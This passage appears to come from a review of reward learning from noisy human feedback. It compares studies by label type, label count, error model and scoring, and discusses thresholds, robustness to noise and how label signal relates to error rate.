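| Work | One label covers | Labels | Errors | Score |
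|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | One 50-step segment, good or bad | 50 or 100 per user, 30 users | Script changes 16% or 28% | User's own standard, 0 to 1 |
| Low and colleagues (TraCeS) | The run so far, good or bad | 1,000 runs with many labels each | Script flips 5% to 20% | Cost and reward |
| Metcalf and colleagues | A pair of segments | 1,000 | Whatever a majority of 50 people gets wrong | Fraction of the return with the true reward |
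| Kharyal and colleagues, user study | One clip, 4 to 12 classes | 100 per person | Unknown | Hidden return |

The studies differ in how many labels they use and in what counts as a label. White and colleagues used 1,000 and 2,000 scripted ratings on their two simulated tasks, while Muslimani and Taylor used as few as 60 numerical scores to match an agent trained on the hidden reward. Kharyal and colleagues count a comparison and a rating as one label each. A comparison requires a person to watch two clips, but a rating on their finest Walker-walk scale, which has 16 classes, can carry four times as many bits.

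The thresholds for a good run are just as hard to compare. One test separates good runs from bad at a score of 0.5 on a weighted average of gait features, another at a total cost of 25, and a third by a person's idea of a good hop. Without knowing the share of truly good runs in each test, readers cannot tell which test was hardest.

The ranking of methods can also change with the data and the amount of noise. *Similarity as Reward Alignment* (2025) presents a method that rewards behaviour resembling a whole set of preferred trajectories, instead of fitting each comparison separately. Its results stayed stable as the share of wrong comparisons rose from 0% to 20%, while those of other methods fell by up to 73% on particular datasets. Some of those methods did better when there were few errors, so testing at a single error rate could have made either approach look better.

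Evaluators with the same error rate can differ greatly in label signal. An evaluator who flips 10% of labels at random has a signal of 0.8. If 10% of runs are good, an evaluator who calls every run bad is also wrong 10% of the time, but has a signal of zero. Comparing results across studies would require p, q and the share of truly good runs, measured at several points in training.
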